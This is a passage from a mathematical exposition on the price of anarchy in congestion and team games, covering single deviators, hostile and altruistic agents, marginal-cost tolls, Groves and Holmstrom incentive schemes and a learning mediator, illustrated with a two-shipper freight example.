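3. The plan's total is therefore at least the sum of $a(f^2 + fz + z^2)$. Since $f^2 + z^2 \ge 2fz$, this is at least three times the sum of $afz$.

The total therefore rises by at most a third, whether or not the agents can split their loads. This limit cannot be lowered for agents that each take one route. Suppose two agents have 1 ton each, one road has a fixed price of 1, and the other has a price of half its load. The plan puts one agent on each road, for a total of 1.5. If the agent on the fixed-price road joins the other, both pay 1 and the total rises to 2, or 4/3 of the plan's total. The deviator pays 1 either way, and a slightly higher fixed price would give it a reason to move.

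An agent that can split its load can raise the total cost by a somewhat smaller factor on two such roads. Suppose 3 tons of other shippers' freight must use a road whose price per ton equals its load in tons, and the deviating agent has 1 ton on a road with a fixed price of 5 per ton. Its best response is to move the whole ton to the first road, which cuts its own cost from 5 to 4 and raises the total cost from 14 to 16, a ratio of 1.14.

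In the worst case, one deviator does much less damage than universal self-interest, which can multiply the total cost by 5/2 when each agent takes one route. In a particular network, though, one deviator can do more damage, as in the two-shipper example. The limit of a third also doesn't cover an agent that raises its own cost by leaving the team optimum, as shipper 2 does if it alone switches to its equilibrium choice.

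## When one agent leaves the equilibrium

An agent can't save money by leaving an equilibrium on its own, though it may save money at the others' expense by leaving the team plan. Its departure from the equilibrium can still lower or raise the group's total cost. The agent might leave out of goodwill, by mistake or to do harm, and its own loss is a poor predictor of the effect on the group.

### What a small move does

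Suppose agent $i$ changes its equilibrium choice by $h$ while the others keep theirs. If the costs are smooth and agent $i$ isn't at the edge of its range, its marginal individual cost is zero at the equilibrium. Expanding both costs to second order gives

$$C_i(u_i^\Diamond + h, u_{-i}^\Diamond) - C_i(u^\Diamond) \approx \tfrac12 h^\top K_i h,$$

$$C(u_i^\Diamond + h, u_{-i}^\Diamond) - C(u^\Diamond) \approx \theta_i^\top h + \tfrac12 h^\top H_{ii} h.$$

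Here $K_i$ and $H_{ii}$ are the second derivatives of $C_i$ and $C$ with respect to agent $i$'s own choice, and $\theta_i$ is the agent's gradient mismatch at the equilibrium. For a small move, the agent's loss is proportional to the square of the move, while the change in the total is proportional to the move.

For shipper 1, the mismatch is 14/15 and both curvatures are 4. If the shipper changes its load on the shared road by $t$ tons, it loses $2t^2$ and the total changes by $\frac{14}{15}t + 2t^2$.

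| Move from the equilibrium | Mover's loss | Change in total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipper 1 takes 0.05 tons off the shared road | 0.005 | −0.042 | 3.074 |
| Shipper 1 minimises the total | 0.109 | −0.109 | 3.007 |
| Shipper 1 returns to its part of the plan | 0.142 | −0.107 | 3.009 |
| Shipper 1 puts its whole ton on the shared road | 1.076 | +1.760 | 4.876 |
| Shipper 2 minimises the total | 0.009 | −0.009 | 3.107 |
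| Shipper 2 returns to its part of the plan | 0.009 | +0.027 | 3.142 |

In the first row, the carrier gains about eight times what shipper 1 loses. At the team plan, by contrast, a small move by shipper 1 saves it a first-order amount and barely changes the total.

Shipper 1 alone can close about 94% of the gap between the equilibrium and the plan by cutting its load on the shared road to 1/30 of a ton. Shipper 2 alone cannot close much of it. If only shipper 2 switches to its part of the plan, the total even rises, because the plan puts more of shipper 2's load on the shared road than the equilibrium does, and shipper 1 has not cut its own load there.

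One agent's influence shrinks as the group grows. Among identical shippers with 1 ton each, one that tries to minimise the total can close 75% of the gap in a group of two, 38% in a group of ten and 4% in a group of a hundred. In the two larger groups, it takes all its freight off the shared road and has no more to remove.

The first-order argument fails if the agent is at the edge of its range. When shipper 2 has 5 tons, shipper 1 keeps its freight off the shared road, where its marginal individual cost would be 0.5. Moving 0.05 tons there would raise its own cost by 0.03, mostly a first-order loss, and the total cost by 0.155.

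### Small mistakes in a large economy

Akerlof and Yellen built a theory of business cycles on this asymmetry in 1985. A firm's profit curve is flat at its best price, so if the money supply changes a little and the firm leaves its price or wage alone, its loss is second-order in the size of the change. But if some firms do this, the effect on real activity is first-order. Akerlof and Yellen call this behaviour *near-rational*. Because of it, even an anticipated change in the money supply can affect output.

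The same thing happens with the shippers. Suppose shipper 2's load rises from 2 to 2.2 tons, and shipper 1 keeps its 4/15 of a ton on the shared road instead of recalculating. After shipper 2 adjusts, shipper 1 loses 0.00125 by not recalculating, but the total cost is 0.027 higher than at the new equilibrium. If shipper 2's load rises by half as much, shipper 1 loses a quarter as much (0.0003), but the extra total cost falls only by about half, to 0.013.

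One inert agent is enough here because there are only two agents. In an economy of many small firms, one firm's failure to update its price has almost no effect, so the theory requires a sizeable share of firms to be near-rational. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* reaches a similar conclusion for competitive markets, where some fraction of firms hires and produces more whenever demand rises.

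### Why equilibria are usually inefficient

The first-order term vanishes only if the mismatch is zero, which would be a coincidence in most games. Dubey made this precise in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, a 1983 working paper that became a journal article in 1986. He uses *Pareto efficiency*, meaning that no joint change can make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Any joint choice that minimises the sum of the individual costs is efficient, so an inefficient equilibrium can't be the social optimum.

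Dubey proves that in almost all games with smooth payoffs, any efficient equilibrium has at least one player at a corner of its choice set. "Almost all" means that the result holds for a set of typical games, that every other game has typical games arbitrarily close to it, and that a typical game stays typical after any small enough change.

With two agents who each choose a number, the reason fits in one matrix:

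$$\begin{pmatrix} \partial C_1/\partial u_1 & \partial C_1/\partial u_2 \\ \partial C_2/\partial u_1 & \partial C_2/\partial u_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At an interior equilibrium both diagonal entries are zero. Efficiency requires the two rows to be linearly dependent, since otherwise some joint move lowers both costs. With a zero diagonal, the rows are dependent only if another entry is also zero, which means that one agent's choice has no marginal effect on the other's cost. At the shippers' equilibrium the other entries are 4/15 and 14/15, so the equilibrium is inefficient. If both shippers take 0.05 tons off the shared road, shipper 1 saves 0.006 and shipper 2 saves 0.039.

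A single agent could not bring about this improvement, because an agent never gains by leaving an equilibrium alone. One agent can often lower the total, but at least two must move for everyone who moves to be better off.

Dubey illustrates the theorem with an example by J. Rogawski. Two players each choose one coordinate of a point in a square, and each wants the point to be close to a private target. Suppose the targets are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.8). Player 1 sets the first coordinate to 0.3 and player 2 sets the second to 0.8, so the point is 0.4 away from both targets. At (0.5, 0.6) it would be only 0.28 away from both. If both targets lie beyond the left side of the square, however, player 1 chooses 0 and the equilibrium is efficient. It stays efficient when the targets shift slightly. The freight equilibrium with 5 tons for shipper 2 persists under small changes in the same way.

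The theorem doesn't give the size of the inefficiency. If a carrier sets its charges so that each shipper's marginal cost almost matches the team's, the equilibrium will typically still be inefficient, but the bound with $\kappa$ shows that the loss shrinks with the square of the mismatch.

### Approximate equilibria and play that never settles

Real agents may ignore very small savings. A joint choice is an *approximate equilibrium* if no agent can save more than some small amount by changing its own choice. Suppose neither shipper acts on a saving of less than 0.005, which is about 0.6% of shipper 1's cost and 0.2% of shipper 2's. Each shipper's load can then be up to 0.05 tons away from its best response, and the total can be anywhere between 3.074 and 3.173. The gap above the plan's total can therefore be a third smaller than at the exact equilibrium, or one and a half times as large.

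Worst-case ratios change more gently. If every agent pays at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the cost of its best response, the smoothness argument from the previous section gives a ratio of at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)\lambda}{1-(1+\varepsilon)\mu}.$$

For agents that each take one route on roads with affine prices, the price of anarchy is 2.5 at $\varepsilon = 0$ and 2.89 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

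The agents may also never settle into an equilibrium. An agent has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average cost is no higher than if it had repeated the best single choice throughout. Simple learning rules achieve this. When every agent has no regret, the step of the smoothness argument that used the equilibrium condition holds on average over the rounds, so the same limit applies to the average total cost. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) proved that in several broad classes of games the resulting "price of total anarchy" matches the ordinary price of anarchy.

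These limits compare play with the optimum, so they do not guarantee that a group starting near the optimum will stay there. In *The Price of Uncertainty*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour let costs fluctuate by a factor of up to $1+\varepsilon$ while agents take turns responding to the costs they currently see. In games where users of a service split its price and there are only a few agents of each type, fluctuations of constant size can move $n$ agents from an equilibrium near the optimum to one that costs roughly $n$ times as much. With many agents of each type, the increase stays within a constant factor. But if agents accept any improvement instead of looking for the best one, even exponentially small fluctuations can cause exponentially large increases.

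### Hostile agents

A hostile agent disregards its own costs. If shipper 1 wanted to harm shipper 2, it would put its whole ton on the shared road. Shipper 2 would move some of its freight off that road, but its cost would still rise from 2.258 to 2.875.

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the *price of malice*, which compares the worst equilibrium when $b$ players are hostile with the worst equilibrium when none are. The paper measures each against the optimum and counts only the selfish players' costs. In its game, each of $n$ computers in a grid can install virus protection at a cost of 1 or risk a loss of $L$. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads to all unprotected computers connected to it. The hostile computers pretend to be protected.

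With $L = 100$, 10,000 computers in a 100-by-100 grid are in equilibrium when every second column is protected. An unprotected computer has a 1% chance of infection, so its expected loss is 1, the same as the price of protection, and the total cost is 10,000. If one computer in a protected column is hostile, it connects the unprotected columns on either side. The 200 computers in those columns now face an expected loss of 2.01 each, and the total cost rises by 2%. Ten hostile computers in neighbouring protected columns connect eleven unprotected columns, and the total cost more than doubles, to 21,100.

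Moscibroda and colleagues prove that the price of malice in this game is of the order of $1 + b^2/L + b^3/(sL)$, where $s$ is the number of selfish computers, until there are enough hostile computers to connect all the unprotected columns. Above that number it is of the order of $L$. In a large grid, one hostile computer raises the total cost only slightly, but the increase can be large if even a thousandth of the computers are hostile.

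But a single hostile player may be enough to stop the others from settling. In a chain of computers, one that keeps switching its protection on and off can make its neighbours switch forever, because each change makes their last decision wrong. One hostile computer can't do this if every computer is connected to every other, but two can do it in any network.

Balcan and colleagues also found that one hostile player can do great damage in *set-cover games*, where each player joins one of the sets open to it and the members of each set split its cost. The hostile player can lead the others from an equilibrium near the optimum to one that costs on the order of $n$ times as much. For example, suppose ten players share a service that costs 10, and one of them could use another service that costs 1.9. If the hostile player joins the second service, the player with that option would pay 0.95 there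 instead of 1, so it switches. The hostile player then leaves, and the total cost is 11.9. The nine players still sharing the first service now pay 1.11 each, so the next service used as a lure can cost more. By contrast, the effect is very limited when players choose between identical machines for their jobs.

Road networks lie somewhere in between. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) studies drivers who are each too small to affect congestion and one hostile player who controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the traffic. The paper defines the price of malice as the relative rise in the other drivers' delay per unit of $\varepsilon$, as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. It is therefore a first-order measure, like the mismatch.

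In one of their networks, $m$ parallel routes each have one congestible road, and extra links let the hostile traffic pass through all $m$ roads in one trip. The price of malice is $d(m-1)$, where $d$ measures how steeply delay rises with traffic. With five routes and delay proportional to traffic, 1% of hostile traffic makes everybody else 4% slower. The damage depends heavily on the network's shape. If a hostile player can only choose among parallel links with linear delays, *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (2009) shows that the slowdown is at most a factor of $1 + \alpha/2$ when the player controls a share $\alpha$ of the traffic. Adding one path that uses all the links makes the damage proportional to their number.

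For agents that each take one route, one hostile agent can double everybody's cost. Suppose each selfish agent is alone on a road whose price equals its number of users, and the hostile agent's route includes all these roads. Every price then rises from 1 to 2. The smoothness argument also gives a limit on the damage. If $y$ agents use a road at the optimum, $k$ hostile agents can add at most $aky$ to what they would pay there, where $a$ is the slope of its price. This is at most $k$ times $ay^2$, the part of the road's optimal cost that depends on the load. Adding it to the earlier inequality raises $\lambda$ from $5/3$ to $5/3 + k$, so the selfish agents pay at most

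$$\frac{5+3k}{2}$$

times their optimal total. This is 2.5 with no hostile agents and 4 with one. The argument doesn't depend on what the hostile agents want, so it also covers agents that are merely faulty. Roth (2008), in *The Price of Malice in Linear Congestion Games*, analyses the same class of games for selfish players who have no regret.

A group may not know whether it has a hostile member. In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008), each player is hostile with some probability, and the price of malice depends on the expected number of hostile players, which can be less than one.

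### When hostility helps

Babaioff and colleagues also found a network in which hostile traffic makes the other drivers faster. They call this the "windfall of malice", and it is related to the Braess paradox. At the original equilibrium, selfish drivers crowd onto a set of congestible roads and nobody uses a road with a fixed delay. The hostile traffic takes a route through every congestible road and slows them all, so some selfish drivers switch to the fixed-delay road. This reduces congestion on the roads that the others share. If delays are proportional to traffic, the price of malice is $-1/9$, so replacing 10% of the traffic with hostile traffic cuts everybody else's delay by about 1.1%. If delays rise with the $d$-th power of traffic, the price is $-d/9$, so the benefit grows without limit as $d$ increases.

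The hostile player in this model maximises the harm given the routes the others currently take, and doesn't anticipate that they will respond. A player that anticipated their response could choose a different route.

Fear can have a similar effect without an attack. In the virus game, Moscibroda and colleagues suppose that the selfish players know how many hostile players there are but not where, and that each prepares for the worst case. The selfish players may then buy more protection, which also benefits their neighbours. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that this improves the total by at most a factor of $48/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 27, but they don't show that any network comes close to that bound.

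A group would prefer to have the benefit without the hostile player. *Fear in Mediation* examines whether a mediator who proposes an action to each player could provide that benefit. For a large class of games, including the road networks of Babaioff and colleagues, no mediator can improve on the best equilibrium.

### Altruists who make things worse

One would expect agents that care about the total to do better than selfish ones, as shipper 1 does when it minimises the total. But Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found that altruism can raise the worst-case ratio. Suppose each agent takes one route, prices are linear, and every agent gives weight $1-\alpha$ to its own cost and $\alpha$ to the total. The worst ratio, as *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* reports it, is

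$$\frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha}.$$

It rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 2.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3 for agents that care only about the total.

The three-agent game from the previous section shows how this can happen. Three altruists stay on their long routes because the first switch would raise the total. A selfish agent is indifferent about making that switch, and if one happens to make it, the others will follow, because each further switch lowers the total.

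The effect of altruism depends on the type of game. According to work described in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013), the worst ratio falls as altruism rises in the single-resource games discussed earlier and in games where each agent is too small to affect congestion. In a class of games about building infrastructure, the worst ratio is 2 at every level of altruism. Altruism can also eliminate every equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice. Hoefer and Skopalik show in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that this often happens when some agents are altruistic, but never when delays are affine.

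### How fragile the worst cases are

The three-agent trap depends on an exact tie, and Hill and colleagues proved that the worst games for selfish agents always have such ties. Seaton and Brown (2021), in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, found a similar fragility in games with faulty agents. In these games, each agent picks one resource, and the group's goal is to maximize the total value of the resources picked by at least one agent. A normal agent values a resource by how much picking it would add to that total. A faulty agent can't see the others, so it picks the most valuable resource available to it.

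Without faults, the group always achieves at least half of the best possible value. With $k$ faulty agents, the guarantee is $1/(1+k)$, so one faulty agent leaves it at one half and each additional one lowers it. In the worst case for ten faulty agents, everybody can pick one common resource of value 1, and each faulty agent also has a private resource of value 1. If the faulty agents all choose the common resource, the group gets 1 out of a possible 11.

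But a faulty agent is indifferent between the two resources, and a tiny increase in the value of the private ones would lead all ten to make the optimal choice. Seaton and Brown measure the change needed by the distance $D$, the smallest total increase in the resources' values that gives the game an optimal equilibrium. They prove that the group achieves at least $1/(1+k-D)$ or one half of the best possible value, whichever is lower. If each private resource is worth 0.5, then $D = 5$ and the guarantee rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

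In the simulations, agents usually choose the option they think is best but sometimes choose another, more often when it seems nearly as good. With $D = 1$, agents that hardly ever made mistakes achieved about 9% of the best value. A moderate rate of mistakes raised this to 46%, but a higher rate lowered it again because agents wasted their choices on worthless resources. With ten faulty agents and $D = 1$, an agent that mistakenly picks its private resource loses 0.1 by its own reckoning but adds 0.9 to the group's total. Each such mistake helps by the same amount, so the group needs many of them to get close to the optimum.

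Guarantees can also fail when agents never settle at an equilibrium. Konda, Chandan and Marden (2024), in *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium*, study agents whose best responses cycle. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of joint choices that the agents never leave once they reach it. For any smoothness constants with $\mu > \lambda$, Konda and colleagues construct a two-agent game that satisfies the smoothness inequality, but in which the agents end up cycling among joint choices that are worth nothing to the group.

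They recover a guarantee by limiting how far each agent's objective can differ from the group's. In one example, $n$ radios choose between two channels to avoid interfering with each other, and each radio's estimates of the interference are accurate only to within a factor $\alpha$. The group achieves at least

$$\frac{1}{3\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)n}$$

of the best possible value. This is a third if the estimates are exact. If they are accurate to within a factor of 0.95, the guarantee falls to 0.27 for ten radios and 0.08 for a hundred.

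## Changing what agents pay so that equilibrium meets the plan

Threats can't hold shipper 1 to the plan because it prefers the equilibrium. A carrier that controls prices can instead charge each shipper for the harm it ignores, which the gradient mismatch $\theta_i$ measures. The charge can take two forms.

With a *fixed rate*, agent $i$ pays $\theta_i(u^*)$ per unit of its choice, where $u^*$ is the team plan. Its marginal cost at the plan then equals the marginal team cost, so the plan satisfies the equilibrium condition if each agent's own cost is convex in its own choice.

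With a *varying rate*, the agent always pays the mismatch at the current joint choice, so its marginal cost matches the team's everywhere and the team cost is a potential. If the team cost is also smooth and convex, every equilibrium is team-optimal, as proved in an earlier section.

At the two shippers' plan, the mismatch is $(1, 0)$. The fixed rate is therefore 1 per ton for shipper 1's use of the shared road and nothing for shipper 2's. The equilibrium conditions become

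$$4x_1 + x_2 = 1, \qquad x_1 + 4x_2 = 4,$$

and their only solution is the plan, $(0, 1)$. Nobody pays the toll, because shipper 1 keeps its whole ton on its private road.

If the carrier sets a lower toll $t$, the total still exceeds the plan's total by $(1-t)^2$ times the original gap of 0.116, so half the correct toll removes three quarters of the gap.

The toll has to distinguish between the shippers, as the table shows.

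| Toll per ton on the shared road | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.933 | 3.116 |
| 0.5 for shipper 1 only | 0.133 | 0.967 | 3.029 |
| 1 for shipper 1 only | 0 | 1 | 3.000 |
| 0.5 for both | 0.167 | 0.833 | 3.056 |
| 1 for both | 0.067 | 0.733 | 3.116 |

Charging both shippers 1 per ton leaves the total the same as with no toll and drives shipper 2 off a road it uses in the plan. The best uniform toll, 0.5, removes only about half the gap. A single toll per road works better in ordinary traffic, where each driver has a negligible effect on congestion and all drivers on a road ignore the same harm to others.

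The fixed rate can also fail if there are several equilibria. In an earlier example, two agents each wanted only to match the other, while the team wanted both to choose 1. The mismatch at the plan is zero, so the fixed rate is zero and every matching pair remains an equilibrium. Under the varying rate, the plan is the only equilibrium.

### Who gains and who loses

Under the toll, shipper 1 pays 1 instead of the 0.858 it pays at the untolled equilibrium, so it has no reason to accept the toll unless the carrier compels or compensates it. Shipper 2 pays 2 instead of 2.258, so any transfer from shipper 2 to shipper 1 between 0.142 and 0.258 leaves both better off than without the toll. With a transfer of 0.2, they pay 0.8 and 2.2, and each saves 0.058.

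One way to combine the toll with the transfer is to give shipper 1 a free allowance of 0.2 tons on the shared road. Shipper 1 pays shipper 2 1 per ton above the allowance, and shipper 2 pays shipper 1 the same rate for each ton below it. Shipper 1 then uses none of its allowance and collects 0.2. If the allowance were instead 0.267 tons, shipper 1's load at the untolled equilibrium, shipper 2 would pay 2.267 in total, slightly more than without the scheme.

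When the plan puts both shippers on the shared road, both pay tolls. Suppose shipper 2 has 1.5 tons. The plan is then $(1/6, 2/3)$, and the correct tolls are 2/3 per ton for shipper 1 and 1/6 per ton for shipper 2. Each shipper pays 0.111, for a total of 0.222, but the plan saves only 0.056 compared with the equilibrium. If the carrier kept the revenue, the shippers together would be worse off than with no toll.

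The shippers can avoid this by paying each other. Each receives an amount that depends only on the other's load, so the payments don't weaken either toll. Here the payments cancel out.

### When the carrier relies on what shippers report

To set these charges, the carrier has to know the shippers' loads. Suppose it asks them, calculates the plan from their answers, and decides how much each may send by the shared road. If shipper 1 has 1 ton but reports 1.5, the carrier assigns a third of a ton of shipper 1's freight and 0.833 tons of shipper 2's to the shared road. Shipper 1 follows the carrier's instructions and pays 0.833, less than under the plan for the true loads or at the equilibrium. Shipper 2 pays 2.333, and the total is 3.167, higher than at the equilibrium.

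Groves (1973) studied this problem in *Incentives in Teams* for a firm whose units are linked only through decisions made by its head. He wanted pay rules that would make self-interested managers behave like a team, and he began with two familiar ones. Paying a wage only for the correct decision works, but the head must already know which decision is correct. Paying each manager a share of the firm's total profit also works in his model, and the head needs to know only the total, but one manager's mistake lowers everyone's pay.

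Groves then considers a firm in which each unit keeps its own profit, so a manager may gain by sending the head false information. He looks for a pay rule that uses only information the head already has. His rule adds the results of all the other units, as the head calculates them from the reports, to each manager's own result, and subtracts an amount that the manager's own report cannot affect. Each manager then does best when the whole firm does best.

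Applied to the shippers, this rule charges shipper 1 the amount by which shipper 2's cost exceeds 2, which is what shipper 2 would pay if shipper 1 had no freight. Under the true plan the charge is zero. If shipper 1 reported 1.5 tons, it would save 0.167 on its own freight but be charged 0.333.

### When only the total can be observed

All of these charges depend on knowing what each agent did or reported. Sometimes a group can observe only its joint result, as when several people write a report together. Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that dividing the result among the members then cannot produce efficient effort.

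*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) describes a team of $n > 1$ agents. Agent $i$ chooses an effort $a_i$ at a cost of $v_i(a_i)$, and the efforts together produce output $x$. A sharing rule pays agent $i$ an amount $s_i(x)$ that depends only on output, and the payments always add up to $x$.

If the rule is smooth, the argument takes three lines:

1. Effort is efficient when the marginal output of each agent's effort equals its marginal cost, so $\partial x/\partial a_i = v_i'$.
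2. Agent $i$ chooses that effort for itself only if $s_i' \cdot \partial x/\partial a_i = v_i'$. Together with line 1, this means $s_i' = 1$, so each agent must receive the whole of any extra output.
3. The payments add up to $x$, so the slopes $s_i'$ add up to 1. They cannot all equal 1 if there is more than one agent.

Border points out that this does not cover rules with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target, and gives a proof that does. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small $\varepsilon$. Any one agent could have caused this by working less, and nobody can tell which. To deter all of them, the rule must cut every agent's pay by at least what that agent would have saved. Near the efficient point each would have saved about $\varepsilon$, so total pay must fall by about $n\varepsilon$, but there is only $\varepsilon$ less output to share.

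The loss can be large. Suppose output is the sum of the agents' efforts, and effort $a$ costs an agent $a^2/2$. The efficient effort is 1 for each agent. If $n$ agents split the output equally, each chooses effort $1/n$. Two agents then achieve a surplus (output minus the cost of effort) of 0.75 out of a possible 1, and ten agents achieve 0.95 out of a possible 5.

### Breaking the budget

Holmstrom's remedy is to drop the requirement that payments always add up to output. With two agents, an outside party could pay each 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. An agent that slacks saves at most 0.5 in effort and loses 1, so full effort is an equilibrium. If both work, they receive the whole output. Holmstrom sees this as a reason for firms to have owners who don't do the work, since someone has to keep what the agents forfeit.

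The bonus rule has a second equilibrium in which nobody works. If one agent makes no effort, the other would need an effort of 2 to reach the target, which would cost 2 and earn 1.

*Holmstrom (1999)* describes another rule, which charges every agent the full shortfall. If output is 1.9, each agent receives 0.9 and 0.1 goes to waste. Each agent bears the whole loss from its own slacking, so it chooses an effort of 1 even if the other agent does less, and the bad equilibrium disappears. The rule works only if agents can pay fines, because each would owe 1 if both did nothing.

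The notes also raise the problem of commitment. Once output has fallen short, the agents would all rather share the 0.1 than destroy it. If they expect to share it, they are back to sharing the whole output, and the incentive is gone.

Giving the forfeited amount to an outsider creates a different problem, because the outsider then profits when the total cost rises. Suppose the carrier pays for the roads and bills shipper 1 for $C - 2.2$ and shipper 2 for $C - 0.8$, where $C$ is the total cost. Each shipper pays the full amount of any increase in $C$, so both keep to the plan and pay 0.8 and 2.2. But if $C$ rises by 0.1, the carrier collects 0.2 more and makes a profit of 0.1, so the shippers have to trust the carrier not to cause or invent an increase.

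### Ways around the theorem

The theorem assumes a single measure of output. *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with $m$ dimensions. It finds that if $m$ is greater than the total number of dimensions of effort divided by $n-1$, there is almost always an efficient rule that shares out all the output and doesn't rely on unlimited fines. If each agent chooses one level of effort, a team of three or more needs two measures of output to meet this condition, and a team of two needs three.

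Information about who worked harder also helps. *How to share it out* (2017) derives an efficient rule that always shares out the whole output and depends on information such as an imperfect ranking of the members' efforts. In the two-agent example, suppose each agent is ranked first with probability equal to its share of the total effort, and the agent ranked first receives the whole output. Each agent's expected pay then equals its own effort, so it chooses an effort of 1.

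Winner-takes-all pay suits only agents who don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally work for risk-averse agents. Their risk aversion makes another deterrent possible, a "massacre" contract that punishes everyone except one agent when output is low. Rasmusen shows that this contract can achieve efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other budget-balancing contract.

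### A mediator that adjusts the agents' costs

A road operator can usually observe who drives where, so Holmstrom's theorem doesn't stop it from setting charges. The harder task is to work out the right ones for many vehicles on many roads. Xu and colleagues propose a method for this in the sequel to the freight paper. A *mediator*, such as a network operator, knows the team plan and can alter the weights in each member's cost through prices or incentives. It picks the list of adjustments $a$ that minimises

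$$\tfrac12\,\|u^\Diamond(a) - u^*\|^2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\|a\|^2,$$

where $u^\Diamond(a)$ is the equilibrium after the adjustments and $\rho$ is a small penalty on large ones.

Some quadratic models have a formula for the adjustments. If the congestion term depends on the average of all $N$ members' choices, the mediator changes each member's weight on congestion to $2\beta$, its weight on its own choice to $\alpha - \beta/N$ and its linear weight to $\gamma$, where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the team's weights. Marginal individual costs then equal marginal team costs everywhere.

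The shippers' costs fit this form with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, so the formula doubles the weight on congestion and cuts the weight on a shipper's own load to zero. On net, this charges each shipper $x_1x_2$, the varying toll described above. These changes don't depend on how much freight the shippers have, so the carrier can make them without calculating the plan.

When no formula is available, the mediator searches for the adjustments numerically. For each set of adjustments, it computes the equilibrium and how a slight change in each adjustment would move it, then changes them all in the direction that brings the equilibrium closer to the plan. Xu and colleagues use Adam, a common method for training neural networks, which sets a separate step size for each adjustment based on its recent rates of change. They prove that the search approaches points where no small change gives a first-order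 improvement, though such points need not be the best overall.

Because of the penalty, the best adjustment in this sense can leave the equilibrium short of the plan. Suppose the mediator can set only shipper 1's toll. With $\rho = 0.01$ it chooses a toll of 0.88, which leaves just over 1% of the gap in cost. With $\rho = 0.1$ it chooses 0.43, which leaves about a third.

### Learning how members respond

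The mediator may not know the members' costs. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the unknowns are the weights that determine how much each member's choice adds to congestion. The mediator tries several sets of adjustments, observes the equilibrium after each one, and looks for the weights that come closest to making every observed choice a best response. Finding these weights is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it reliably.

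Suppose the carrier does not know the weight $w$ that shipper 2's load has in shipper 1's marginal cost, so that shipper 1's equilibrium condition is $4x_1 + wx_2 = 2$. If the carrier observes loads of 4/15 and 14/15, it can conclude that $w = 1$. Observing an agent at the edge of its range gives only a bound on the weights. For example, if shipper 2 has 5 tons and shipper 1 stays off the shared road, the carrier learns only that $w$ is at least 0.8.

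Xu and colleagues tested the method with four vehicles on the Sioux Falls network. The true weights were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. After six observed equilibria, the mediator's estimate was off by 0.0005. They also compared this mediator with one that wrongly assumed equal weights, and Adam with ordinary gradient descent.

| Mediator's model | Search method | Final distance from the plan | Final gap in team cost | Search steps |
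|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (equal weights) | Gradient descent | 0.877 | 0.55 | 640 |
| Wrong (equal weights) | Adam | 0.824 | 0.36 | 400 |
| Learned | Gradient descent | 0.027 | 0.001 | 636 |
| Learned | Adam | 0.0046 | 0.0001 | 340 |

Learning the weights cuts the gap in cost by a factor of several hundred or more, while switching to Adam with the wrong model cuts it by only about a third. The comparison doesn't include a mediator that makes no adjustments, so it doesn't show whether steering with the wrong model is better than leaving the vehicles alone.

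Xu and colleagues also limited which weights the mediator could change. Adjusting all of them, or only each vehicle's weights on its own flow, closed the distance almost completely. Adjusting only the linear charges left a very small distance, and adjusting only the congestion weights worked less well. Linear charges alone could have made the plan an equilibrium, because the mediator could set each vehicle's charge on each road equal to the mismatch at the plan. The distance they left must therefore come from the penalty or from where the search stopped.

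The method depends on strong assumptions. The mediator must know the plan, although Xu and colleagues suggest that if it doesn't, it can instead minimise the mismatch at the equilibrium, since the mismatch limits how far the equilibrium can be from the plan. The mediator must also be able to change each member's costs separately, which a single road toll cannot do. Members must respond honestly during the trial rounds. Xu and colleagues mention that members may hide their weights on purpose, but such members might also mislead the mediator in those rounds, much as shipper 1 gained by overstating its load. The model also leaves out whether members would accept the adjustments.

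### When a marginal-cost toll backfires

The varying toll is safe for the two shippers because they can split their loads and the team cost is convex. If each agent must send its whole load along one route, the same toll can make the outcome worse. The marginal-cost toll on a road with $k$ users then charges each user $k-1$ times the amount by which the last user raised the price. Each agent pays what it adds to the total cost, so the optimum is an equilibrium, but other equilibria may be much worse.

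*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two users in which the worst equilibrium has a total cost of 2 without tolls and 6 with them. In one game with these totals, each user's cost on a road equals the number of users on that road. Each user can take its own direct road or a detour of three roads, one of which is the other user's direct road. If both take their direct roads, the total cost is 2.

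If both take their detours, each has a cost of 3, and the total is 6. Without tolls, either user could switch to its direct road, share it with the other, and lower its cost to 2, so the detours are not an equilibrium. With the toll, a road with one user still costs 1, but a road with two users costs each of them 3. Switching no longer saves anything, so both may stay on their detours.

The same happens in the three-agent game from an earlier section, where an agent on its long route paid 5 whether it stayed or switched. With the marginal-cost toll, an agent pays 7 if it stays and 8 if it switches, so the equilibrium no longer depends on indifferent agents choosing to stay. A small fixed toll on every road would instead make every agent prefer to switch, because the long route has three roads and the short one has two.

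Paccagnan and colleagues calculate the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost under several kinds of toll. Some of these tolls depend only on the cost function of the road they apply to, so the planner can set them without knowing the network or where people are going.

| Highest power of load in the price | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed toll | Best toll that varies with the number of users |
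|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
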